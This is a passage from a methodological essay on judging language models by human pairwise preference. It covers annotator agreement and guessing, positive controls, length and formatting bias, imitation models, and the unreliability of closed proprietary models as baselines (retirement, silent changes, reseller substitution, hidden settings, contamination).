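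However, their method could not have revealed much carelessness, because none of their ten categories covers it. If one annotator guesses on a pair in which one answer is much longer, a researcher looking for a cause will probably attribute the disagreement to length. The finding is good evidence that people had plausible reasons to disagree, but weaker evidence that those reasons explain their votes.

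Careful people can also disagree almost as much as people guessing at random. Zhao and colleagues recruited four committed computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and rated reasoning, organisation and three other qualities separately. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Agreement was low even when one model was much stronger than the other.

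High agreement needs checking as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 samples, about a third of them specialist tasks in science or programming. Specialists may agree more, but researchers can also raise agreement by removing disputed samples before measuring it. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, while Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 is for the full set.

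Agreement between annotators is least informative when the win rate is near 50 percent. If two answers are equally good, careful annotators will agree on the better one only about half the time, and so will annotators who guess. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need a comparison in which careful annotators should favor one answer.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a comparison with a known answer. In a preference study, researchers can add items that pair the baseline with a model they know to be weaker, and mix them with the real items so that annotators can't tell which are which. If annotators clearly prefer the baseline on the control items but split evenly on the real ones, inattention is a less likely explanation for the even split. If they split evenly on both, the result on the real items is not evidence that the two models are equally good.

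The crowd workers in *AlpacaFarm* could evidently tell models apart. They compared several models with text-davinci-003, Alpaca's original baseline, on 805 prompts. LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning won 6.5 percent of comparisons, the older text-davinci-001 won 32.5 percent and GPT-4 won 69.8 percent.

The LLaMA result also puts an upper limit on g, the share of comparisons on which raters guessed. A model that lost every careful comparison would still win half of the guesses, or g/2 of all comparisons. A win rate of 6.5 percent therefore means that g was at most 13 percent on those items, or about 17 percent allowing for sampling error.

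Annotators can pass an easy control without reading closely, though. LLaMA without fine-tuning often fails to follow instructions, which an annotator can notice by skimming. The same annotator might guess when both answers look competent. A control such as text-davinci-001, which also writes usable answers but loses about two thirds of the time, is a better test of close reading. To test whether annotators miss mistakes, researchers can pair a good answer with a copy that has a factual error added.

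A small control comparison between the baseline and a weaker model will catch only serious problems. Suppose the control has 30 items and careful annotators would prefer the baseline 80 percent of the time. The baseline needs at least 21 wins to be significantly ahead, and with careful annotators it would get them in 94 percent of studies. If annotators guessed 40 percent of the time, the baseline's expected win rate would fall to 68 percent, but it would still get at least 21 wins in about half of studies.

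Comparing a model with several baselines can also help show whether raters were guessing. Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B about twice as often as the reverse, so they were not just guessing. Taori and colleagues reported only Alpaca's comparison with text-davinci-003, so readers cannot check their raters in this way.

### Wins and losses that cancel

A true win rate of 50 percent can describe two different situations. In one, each annotator is equally likely to prefer either model's answer on every prompt. In the other, every annotator prefers the tested model on half of the prompts, perhaps those asking for emails, and the baseline on the other half, perhaps those asking for code. A company that needs a model for writing code could use either model in the first situation, but would be better off with the baseline in the second.

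A score of 50 percent can mean that every vote is a coin flip, or that annotators all agree on each item and each system is preferred on half the items. One vote per item cannot separate these cases. If researchers sample 100 prompts at random, the number of wins has the same distribution in both, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Collecting votes from three annotators per item helps separate them, because all three votes would match 25 percent of the time in the first case (two of eight possible outcomes) and 100 percent of the time in the second.

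Real studies fall in between. If the tested model has a 70 percent chance of winning each vote on half of the prompts and a 30 percent chance on the rest, three annotators will be unanimous on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37 percent of items. With chances of 90 and 10 percent, they will be unanimous on 73 percent. For an even overall score without ties, the general formula is:

share of unanimous items = 0.25 + 0.75r

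Here r is the correlation between two votes on the same item, which also determines the effective sample size. A correlation of 0.4 gives 55 percent. With 100 items, the standard error around 25 percent is about 4 points, so even a 70/30 split would usually be detectable. Extra votes on the same items can therefore show whether a near-even score hides large differences between prompts.

The rate of unanimous agreement expected by chance depends on how many labels annotators can choose from and how evenly they use them. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators give each sample one of four labels. They were unanimous on 39.18 percent of samples, which the paper compares with the 6.25 percent expected if they chose among the four labels at random. That baseline is too low, because people rarely use all labels equally. If the annotators had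 divided their votes evenly between the two answers and never used the other labels, chance would produce unanimity on 25 percent of samples. The observed 39 percent is still well above that, so the verdicts probably depended on the answers.

Different annotators' preferences can also cancel out. Suppose half of all annotators always prefer the tested model's long answers and the other half always prefer the baseline's short ones. Three annotators chosen at random for each item would be unanimous only 25 percent of the time, the same rate as if they had all guessed. To find this pattern, researchers need to calculate a separate win rate for each annotator.

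| Behind a 50 percent score | Unanimous items, three votes | Win rates of individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote is a coin flip | 25% | All near 50% |
| Each model always wins on half of the prompts | 100% | All near 50% |
| Each model always wins with half of the annotators | 25% | Near 0% or 100% |

Zhang and colleagues' results on length and formatting suggest that people often disagree. The seven students who judged short stories also differed widely over which system they preferred. When readers differ like this, an average of 50 percent describes few of them.

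### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated whether annotators can miss a large difference in ability. By then, several groups had fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT or other proprietary models and reported near parity. The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters in the same way. Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from chat servers.

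The researchers recruited 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used 255 prompts that were not in the training data. The workers saw an answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabeled and in random order, and could prefer either or call them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They left out prompts about programming or in languages other than English because crowd workers could not judge those reliably.

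The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This rate counts ties in the imitation model's favor, so it overstates how well the model did, but ChatGPT won only about 30 percent of the comparisons outright. The imitation model therefore won at least as often as ChatGPT unless more than about 40 percent of the verdicts were ties.

Tests with an answer key gave a very different picture. The researchers used MMLU for general knowledge, Natural Questions for facts and HumanEval for programming. Training on the broad set of ChatGPT conversations did not improve accuracy on any of them and sometimes reduced it. These are the scores on Natural Questions, in percent:

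| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT examples of similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The larger model with broad training was about half as accurate as ChatGPT, and less accurate than it had been before any imitation. Training on 6,000 generated examples of similar questions closed much of the gap, so imitation could teach a narrow skill but did not give the model ChatGPT's general knowledge.

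The models did learn ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on the largest set, it did so in 81 percent, close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 classified as authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. One answer about machine learning followed ChatGPT's structure closely, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout.

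Gudibande and colleagues concluded that annotators without expert knowledge or much time can miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer. If annotators judge mostly by style and one model has copied the other's style, their votes will split about evenly regardless of content.

But the difference between the prompts may explain part of the result. The workers judged everyday requests, many of which need little specialised knowledge, and saw no programming tasks. An imitation model could be nearly as good as ChatGPT on those prompts and much worse at answering factual questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check the facts in the 255 pairs and see how workers voted when only one answer was wrong. Either way, the 70 percent was a poor guide to the model's general ability. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so using it in place of the workers would not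 have exposed the problem.

### Length and formatting in human votes

*AlpacaFarm*'s crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62 percent of the time. When only one answer had a list, they preferred it 69 percent of the time. In the related *AlpacaEval* data, four people judged each of about 650 items. One person's verdict matched the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2 percent of the time.

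The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), studied 137,293 decisive votes in French from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. It estimated how the odds of winning change with an answer's length, formatting and language, after allowing for which models were competing. The table shows the change in odds for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, holding the other features constant. The last column converts this into the win rate of a model that would otherwise score 50 percent.

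| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect is small, but small gaps matter when a result is near even. An advantage in bold text alone could move a model from 47 percent to nearly 50. Length mattered much more when both answers were fairly short. In those cases, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent. Adjusting for all the features together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

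Zilinskas and colleagues do not claim that style caused these votes. Better models may also write longer and better-organised answers, so adjusting for style may remove some real quality. If style were only a distraction, adjusting for it should make rankings agree better with tests that have an answer key, but it did not. Across 38 models, the correlation with a broad index of such tests was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

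Other evidence suggests that some voters do rely on appearance. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the website's developers, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the link between bold text and winning was much weaker when people had continued the conversation before voting, at 3.1 percent compared with 15.8 percent. People chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

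*Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small experiment in which two annotators compared formatted text with plain prose of the same content in 30 pairs. They preferred the formatted version in 57 percent of 60 verdicts. Even if the verdicts were independent, the interval would be about 44 to 68 percent, so people may or may not have a preference. On the same pairs, four of five language models used as judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Similarly, *WorldPM* (2025) reports that the predictions of models trained to predict human preferences followed style more closely than the human votes did.

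Length clearly affects how language models judge answers. A later version of *AlpacaEval*, which used a language model as the judge, compared the baseline with the same model under different instructions. The model won 64 percent of the time when told to give as much detail as possible and 23 percent when told to be concise. With a judge like that, a developer could bring a somewhat weaker model up to 50 percent by making it write more.

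### How Alpaca fared later

Five of Alpaca's own authors judged the comparison in which it won 90 times and lost 89. Later evaluations compared Alpaca with the same baseline using other prompts and judges, and it lost more often than it won in all of them.

| Evaluation | Judge | Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, up to 252 prompts | Five student authors | 50.3% (ties excluded) |
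| *AlpacaFarm*, 805 prompts | Crowd workers | 40.7% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 805 prompts | 13 simulated annotators | 39.2% |
| *AlpacaEval*, 805 prompts | GPT-4 | 26.5% |
| *AlpacaEval*, 805 prompts | Claude | 32.3% |
| *AlpacaEval*, 805 prompts | ChatGPT | 45.2% |

The crowd workers' 40.7 percent is the only later figure from human judges. Dubois and colleagues give a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 95 percent interval is about 37 to 44 percent. This interval assumes the votes are independent, but at most 16 workers cast them. If each worker cast about 50 votes, and votes by the same worker had a correlation of 0.05, the interval would be 34 to 47 percent, still below 50. People like these workers therefore preferred text-davinci-003 on this set of prompts.

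Chance may explain some of the drop from 50.3 percent. If every judgement in both studies were independent, two studies with the same true win rate would differ by 9.6 points or more about 2 percent of the time. If the original study's effective sample size were 65, as in the earlier example, they would differ by that much about 14 percent of the time.

The prompts may explain the rest. The 805 prompts include the 252 from the *Self-Instruct* evaluation, on which Alpaca had won 50.3 percent, and 553 from four other sources. If Alpaca did equally well on the 252 again, a score of about 36 percent on the other 553 would produce the overall 40.7. This is plausible because the *AlpacaEval* developers found that, for the same number of prompts, the *Self-Instruct* ones were the worst at separating models. Their analysis used a model judge, so the finding may not hold for human judges. If it does,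 the original evaluation used prompts on which models of different quality tend to get similar scores.

But the judges changed at the same time. The authors may have valued different things from the crowd workers, or recognised their own model's answers. The workers also had to choose a winner, whereas the authors may have been able to declare ties. Without the crowd workers' results for the *Self-Instruct* prompts alone, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the prompts and how much from the judges. Still, the near-even score did not carry over to a broader set of prompts judged by different people.

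*AlpacaFarm*'s simulated annotators, which were OpenAI models with varied instructions, came within two points of the crowd workers for Alpaca but were less accurate for other models, so their figures need separate treatment. They gave ChatGPT 61.4 percent against text-davinci-003, while people gave it 52.9. Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for short answers and suspected that this had lowered its score, because both people and simulated annotators preferred longer ones. ChatGPT's near-even score from people may therefore have hidden a large advantage.

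The fall from about 40 percent in *AlpacaFarm* to 26.5 percent in *AlpacaEval* does not show that GPT-4 is a harsher judge than people are, because the answers from text-davinci-003 also changed. The *AlpacaEval* developers generated new ones and raised the length limit from 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 2,000. They state that this makes the two sets of results incomparable.

*AlpacaEval* compares different judges on the same answers, and Alpaca's win rate ranges from 26.5 percent with GPT-4 as the judge to 45.2 percent with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the less reliable judge. It matched the human majority on 60.0 percent of items, compared with 69.2 percent for GPT-4, and its verdicts varied more when it judged the same item again. Its scores for the strongest and weakest models were also closer to 50 percent. GPT-4's own answers won 95.3 percent of the time with GPT-4 as the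 judge but 73.8 percent with ChatGPT, while text-davinci-001's win rate rose from 15.2 to 28.1 percent.

Guessing would produce that pattern, but it can't explain all of it. One model from the *AlpacaFarm* project scored 41.2 percent with GPT-4 as the judge and 60.2 percent with ChatGPT. Guessing can move a score toward 50 percent but not past it, so the two judges must also have preferred different kinds of answer.

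## What goes wrong when the baseline is a company's closed model?

Nobody can repeat Alpaca's comparison with text-davinci-003 on new prompts, because OpenAI shut that model down on January 4, 2024. The company that owns a closed model decides how long it stays available and can change it without telling anyone. Researchers also can't see all of its settings or its training data. Some of these problems change the win rate, while others change only how to interpret it.

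### Retirement

OpenAI announced the shutdown on July 6, 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, about four months after the Alpaca evaluation. It named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, but later scheduled that model to shut down on September 28, 2026. One of the two models it suggested to replace that one, GPT-5 mini, shuts down on December 11, 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, and from the version of that list online in November 2026.

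| Model | Notice given | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | July 6, 2023 | January 4, 2024 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 version | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but it is giving three months for GPT-4o. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

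When a company withdraws a baseline model, researchers who lose access to it can't extend earlier studies with new prompts. A study with 100 judgements against GPT-5 is too small to show equivalence within 5 points, and after December 11 most researchers won't be able to collect the other 750 or so judgements they would need. They also won't be able to check whether the result depended on a setting, as the *AlpacaEval* developers did when they raised text-davinci-003's length limit and generated new answers.

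### Changes behind the same name

A baseline can also change while it is still available. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version responded less to prompts to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over that period.

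OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so a researcher who recorded the version would have known that the model had changed. A paper that says only "GPT-4" doesn't identify the version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about GPT-4o, which had three dated versions, so the name alone could refer to a different version after each release.

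Sometimes a closed model's answers get worse without a new version. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, so the company didn't open an investigation until late August. Willison (2025) reported in *Anthropic status* that one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and that an earlier fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

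The effect on a win rate depends on the share of bad answers. Suppose a model wins 40 percent of comparisons with a sound baseline and 90 percent when the baseline's answer is degraded. If 2 percent of the baseline's answers are degraded, the model's win rate rises to 41 percent, a change too small for a small study to detect. If 20 percent are degraded, it rises to 50 percent. A fault that affects a few requests over a month therefore matters little, but one that affects most requests for two days could ruin a study that collected all its baseline answers on those days. Collecting the answers over several weeks reduces that risk but makes it more likely that the baseline will change permanently partway through.

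*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happen. Some services return, with each token (a word or part of a word), the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely options. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was far outside a service's normal range.

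The researchers found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a study that collects its baseline answers over a month has about a 7 percent chance of including a change. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, and a shift in probabilities may be too small for a reader to notice in the text. It works only on services that return probabilities, which were 23 percent of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language model services.

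OpenAI's own service had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is reassuring but still compatible with a change every two or three years. One of the 37 suspected changes did affect GPT-4o, but as served by Microsoft's Azure, so a paper should name the service as well as the model. Another 34 were in models with downloadable weights that other companies were hosting. Nebius, one of these hosts, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

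### Does the service deliver the model it names?

Researchers who can't reach or afford an official service sometimes buy access from an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. In its initial sample of papers from two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model through a service used at least one reseller.

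They then tested three popular resellers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each reseller. They also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the known response patterns of many models. Of 24 model services, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official version. The test is probabilistic, so a failure suggests a different model but doesn't prove it. The other 14 resellers may be better or worse.

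If a reseller substitutes a cheaper, weaker model for the baseline, the tested model looks stronger than it is. Suppose the tested model wins 30 percent of comparisons against the real baseline and 70 percent against the substitute. If the reseller sends half of the requests to each, the study will report a 50 percent win rate. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), list this kind of random mixing among the ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Another is to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

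Tests for detecting whether a provider has substituted a different model are improving. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced one that is harder for a provider to recognise because it uses ordinary questions and needs only one request per prompt. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still rates methods that use only a model's outputs as having limited robustness against realistic substitution. For a preference study, the simple precaution is to use the official service and say so.

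### Hidden settings

A company's "model" is often a larger system built around a model. The provider may add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), filters, web search and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. The provider also chooses how the system samples each word from the model's probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, because an outsider can't tell which part of the system produced a good or bad answer.

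A single line in a closed model's system prompt can affect its win rate. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) reproduces a user's discovery that ChatGPT's hidden instructions included "Answer factual questions concisely" after an update in January 2023. People tend to prefer longer answers, so an instruction like this could reduce a baseline's votes. In *AlpacaEval*, instructions about length changed one model's win rate by about 40 points, though the judge was a language model.

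Other settings can also strengthen or weaken the baseline. Web search will help it if annotators judge factual answers. If a filter replaces an answer with a refusal, the tested model will usually win that item. Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers, now matters especially. OpenAI sold GPT-5 Pro as a separate model, but its recommended replacement is GPT-6.1 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". A paper that names only GPT-6.1 Sol therefore leaves out a setting that used to distinguish two products. On *GDPval*, GPT-5.2 Pro's half-tie rate was about seven points above GPT-5.2 Thinking's, a gap that could turn a near-even result into a clear loss.

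Researchers should report the baseline model's dated version, the service, the days they collected the answers, their own system prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit, the tools and the reasoning effort. They should also choose these settings before they see any votes. Otherwise they could try several combinations and keep the one that made the baseline look weakest, or spend more time tuning their own model than the baseline.

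Even careful researchers can't report every setting of a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues note that the major providers don't offer fully deterministic output and that most don't publish their chat products' system prompts. They say that a version and date mainly help readers know when *not* to expect the same behaviour. Using a developer service instead of the chat website removes some of the hidden settings, but the baseline is then not quite the product most readers know.

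### Prompts the baseline may have seen

A baseline will do better on the study's prompts than on new ones if its training data included those prompts along with good answers. Suppose the baseline has seen 30 of 100 prompts. The tested model wins 35 percent of comparisons on those and 55 percent on the rest, so its overall win rate is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 55 = 49 percent. This looks like near-equality, although people would prefer the tested model on new prompts.

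The bias goes the other way if the tested model was trained on the prompts and the baseline wasn't. Researchers can search their own training data for the prompts, but not a proprietary baseline's, so they can't tell which way to correct the score.

Test prompts submitted to a company's model can end up in its training data. Rogers points out that OpenAI could use anything submitted through its developer service before March 1, 2023, and that ChatGPT kept users' conversations unless they opted out. One careless researcher can expose a whole test set this way, so Rogers regards public test prompts as effectively single-use for any company that collects them.

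New prompts help if the baseline is a model version with a known date. A model that finished training in the spring can't have been trained on a prompt written in the autumn, although it may have been trained on many similar ones. Rogers is sceptical of this remedy because it's hard to be more original than the millions of people who have already tried ChatGPT. This objection matters less for a preference study than for a claim about new abilities. If users mostly send familiar kinds of request, wins that the baseline gets from training on similar requests are legitimate, and only training on the test prompts themselves distorts the result.

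Downloadable weights don't solve this problem, because a company can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data secret. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared downloadable models with the best closed ones on 17 tests. The downloadable models were about 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Their developers may have trained on the public questions or similar material, though the private tests may also measure different skills.

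### Training on the baseline's own answers

Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's training examples. This brings the win rate closer to 50 percent, because the two models' answers will be more alike than those of two unrelated models.

Suppose the answers to half of the prompts are so similar that annotators choose at random, and the tested model wins 35 percent of comparisons on the other half. Its overall win rate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 35 = 42.5 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for careless guessing, but if the similar answers really are equally good, an even split between them is correct, and 42.5 percent is the true win rate for the full set of prompts.

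A near-50 percent win rate against the teacher model may not hold on other kinds of requests. A model trained on a teacher's answers will resemble the teacher most on requests like those in its training data. The *Self-Instruct* team wrote both the seed instructions used to generate Alpaca's training examples and the prompts used to test it, so the evaluation may have used the kinds of requests on which imitation works best. A model can also imitate its teacher's style more than its content, as Gudibande and colleagues found with models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

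An even score against the teacher is also less impressive than an even score against an unrelated model of the same strength, because a near-copy would get about 50 percent however good or bad the teacher was. Researchers can test for imitation by adding a second baseline that people rate about as highly as the teacher but that contributed nothing to the training data. If the tested model ties with its teacher but clearly loses to the second baseline, imitation is a likely reason for the even score.

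A team may have trained on the baseline's outputs without querying it, because people post chatbot conversations online and later models train on web text. The team can search its own fine-tuning data for these outputs, but often can't search the data used to train the model it started from.

### How long does a baseline stay strong?

In late 2026, the best available model remains the best for about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracked the top score on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5 had the top score in early June, Claude Fable 5.1 passed it on about September 1, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on December 3. A team that chose Fable 5 as its baseline in June, recruited annotators over the summer and published in December would have compared its model with one that was two releases behind.

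OpenAI's models have changed as quickly. In August 2026 the company advised GPT-5 users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

The win rate measured against Fable 5 in June is still valid in December, but Fable 5 is no longer a strong baseline, so the result no longer suggests that the tested model is close to the best available. If people prefer a new version to the old one 60 percent of the time, the Elo formula predicts that a model level with the old version would win 40 percent of comparisons with the new one. That prediction assumes that preferences between models fit on a single scale, which they often don't, so it can't replace a new comparison. An abstract will stay accurate for longer if it describes the tested model as "level with Claude Fable 5 (June 2026)" rather than "level with a leading model".

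### The argument over closed baselines

Rogers wrote her post a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, when young researchers worried that reviewers would reject any paper without a comparison to it. She proposed, as a rule for reviewers, that a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible "cannot be considered a requisite baseline." She counted a model as open if people could download it, run it offline and share it, and if its developers had documented the training data for each version.

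Her main reason is that a comparison should explain why one model beats another. If a new model beats a closed one, the cause could be the new method, a difference in size or data, or a lucky training run, and nobody outside the company can check which. She rejects closed models only as points of comparison, and accepts that their scores can serve as an upper bound that shows what is achievable and may motivate research.

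She also answers several objections. Some researchers say they can't claim the best results while ignoring a better closed model. She replies that they should instead report an improvement over the best open model. Others say that unknown training data is an old problem, and she replies that it can still do harm.

Others have since adopted much of this position. According to Michaelov and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major language-processing conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines. Michaelov and colleagues themselves conclude that a closed model could in principle support a comparison, but only if its provider fixed the version and disclosed the rest of the system. Like Rogers, they allow a closed model as an "upper baseline (however unstable)". In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), McLoughlin,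 Palmer and colleagues urge psychologists to favour open models and standardise what they report.

Closed models are useful baselines partly because so many people use them. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, describes research in which closed models accounted for about 80 percent of use. Someone deciding whether to replace a paid service with a new model needs a comparison with that service, including its hidden system prompt. Readers have also used the well-known models themselves, so they learn more from "level with GPT-5" than from "level with" a model they have never tried. And if every paper used only open baselines, readers would not know how far the whole group lagged behind closed models.

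Both sides are right about different claims. A closed baseline can support a factual claim about a product, such as "In October 2026, people chose our model about as often as this service." Rogers's objection applies to conclusions about why the models scored as they did, which would need a controlled comparison that an even score against a closed model doesn't provide. Her rule is also narrower than her title suggests, because researchers could still include a closed baseline as long as reviewers didn't demand one.

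### Adding a baseline with downloadable weights

A study can compare the tested model with both a well-known closed model and a fixed model whose weights anyone can download. Later teams can then test their own models against the open model on new prompts, even after the closed one is no longer available.

Using a downloadable model as the baseline used to mean accepting a much weaker one. Raschka calculated that, as of December 3, 2026, closed models had first matched the score of the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, the lag was 177 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Companies may also have had stronger private models earlier than these dates suggest. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag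 since January 2026 at four months.

A lag in months doesn't translate directly into a preference gap. Epoch AI compares the average gap on its index to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On *GDPval*, GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate was more than twice GPT-5's. Yet on Artificial Analysis's later ranking for the same kind of work, Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost level with the leader. Researchers should therefore use their own prompts to compare the two baselines with each other. If annotators clearly prefer one, the comparison also serves as a positive control.

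Comparing all three pairings with 100 judgements each would take 300 judgements. Splitting a study's 100 judgements between two baselines is a poor alternative, because 50 judgements per baseline give an interval of about plus or minus 14 points.

The researchers should run the open baseline from a saved copy of the weights, because Chauvin and colleagues' results show that a model rented from a hosting company could also change without notice. Michaelov and colleagues add that hardware, software and compression of the weights can alter a model's output, so a paper should report those too. Running a very large model is expensive, and some teams will have to choose a smaller one, or rent the large one and record the dates they used it. A smaller model that anyone can run may be more useful to later researchers than the strongest one available.

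Researchers could also check whether the closed baseline had changed by repeating its comparison with the open baseline a few months later. With 100 independent judgements each time, however, the win rate would have to shift by about 20 points for the study to have 80 percent power to detect it. Tracking the closed model's output probabilities, where the service returns them, is far more sensitive and costs almost nothing.

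### Publishing the baseline's saved answers

The easiest protection is to publish the prompts, both models' answers and the individual votes. *ChatLog* (2023) set a precedent on a larger scale by repeatedly collecting ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 test sets, so that others could study how the answers changed.

If a study saves the models' answers, new annotators can judge the same items even after the baseline is no longer available. Other researchers can check the facts, measure the difference in length, look for answers that reveal which model wrote them, or recalculate the win rate with ties counted differently. They can also compare a newer model with the old baseline on the same prompts. If Taori and colleagues had published all of Alpaca's items with the votes, someone could have shown the items to crowd workers and found out how much of Alpaca's later decline came from the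 change of judges.

Saved answers can't show how the baseline would respond to a new prompt, a different system prompt or a higher reasoning effort. They also capture only one attempt at each prompt. If the baseline happened to write a weak answer, every later model will be compared with it, and all their win rates will be too high. Saving five answers per prompt would reduce this problem and add little work, because annotators need to judge only one of them. The files also can't prove which model wrote the answers, so readers have to trust the researchers' record of the service and date.

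Later developers can also train on the published prompts and winning answers, and their models may then beat the saved baseline without being better at anything else. Researchers who want the comparison to last can publish most of the prompts and use the rest to check whether a newer model's lead also appears on prompts it hasn't seen. They should collect the closed baseline's answers to those hidden prompts before the company shuts the model down.

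## Does matching a strong baseline show that the method works?

Matching a strong baseline doesn't by itself show that a training method works, because the score compares two finished models and doesn't show what made either one good. A score of 50 percent could come from a good method applied to a weak starting model or a useless method applied to a strong one. To credit the method, researchers also need a score for the same starting model without it, or with a rival method, on the same prompts. A proprietary baseline can't replace that comparison because it differs from the tested model in size, pretraining text and fine-tuning all at once.

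### One starting model, several methods

Dubois and colleagues ran comparisons that can separate the effect of a training method from that of the starting model. They trained LLaMA 7B in several ways and had crowd workers compare each version's outputs with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts.

| Training given to LLaMA 7B | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples (Alpaca) | 40.7% |
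| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| 10,000 examples, then more fine-tuning on answers that people preferred | 37.9% |
| 10,000 examples, then picking the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| 10,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 55.1% |

The version that scored 50.7 percent writes 1,024 answers to each prompt, and a second model trained on human preferences picks one. The other rows show that ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 37.8 of the 44.2 points gained, and the picking step for 6.4. Readers who saw only the 50.7 percent score might have credited the picking step with matching OpenAI's model.

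The table is also relevant to the forum post that took Alpaca's even score as a sign that reinforcement learning "is not essential". Adding reinforcement learning to the same fine-tuned model raised its win rate by 10.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 15.5 if the judgements are independent. Some of this gain may have come from length alone, because answers became much longer after this step and the workers tended to prefer longer answers.

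### What LIMA's comparisons support

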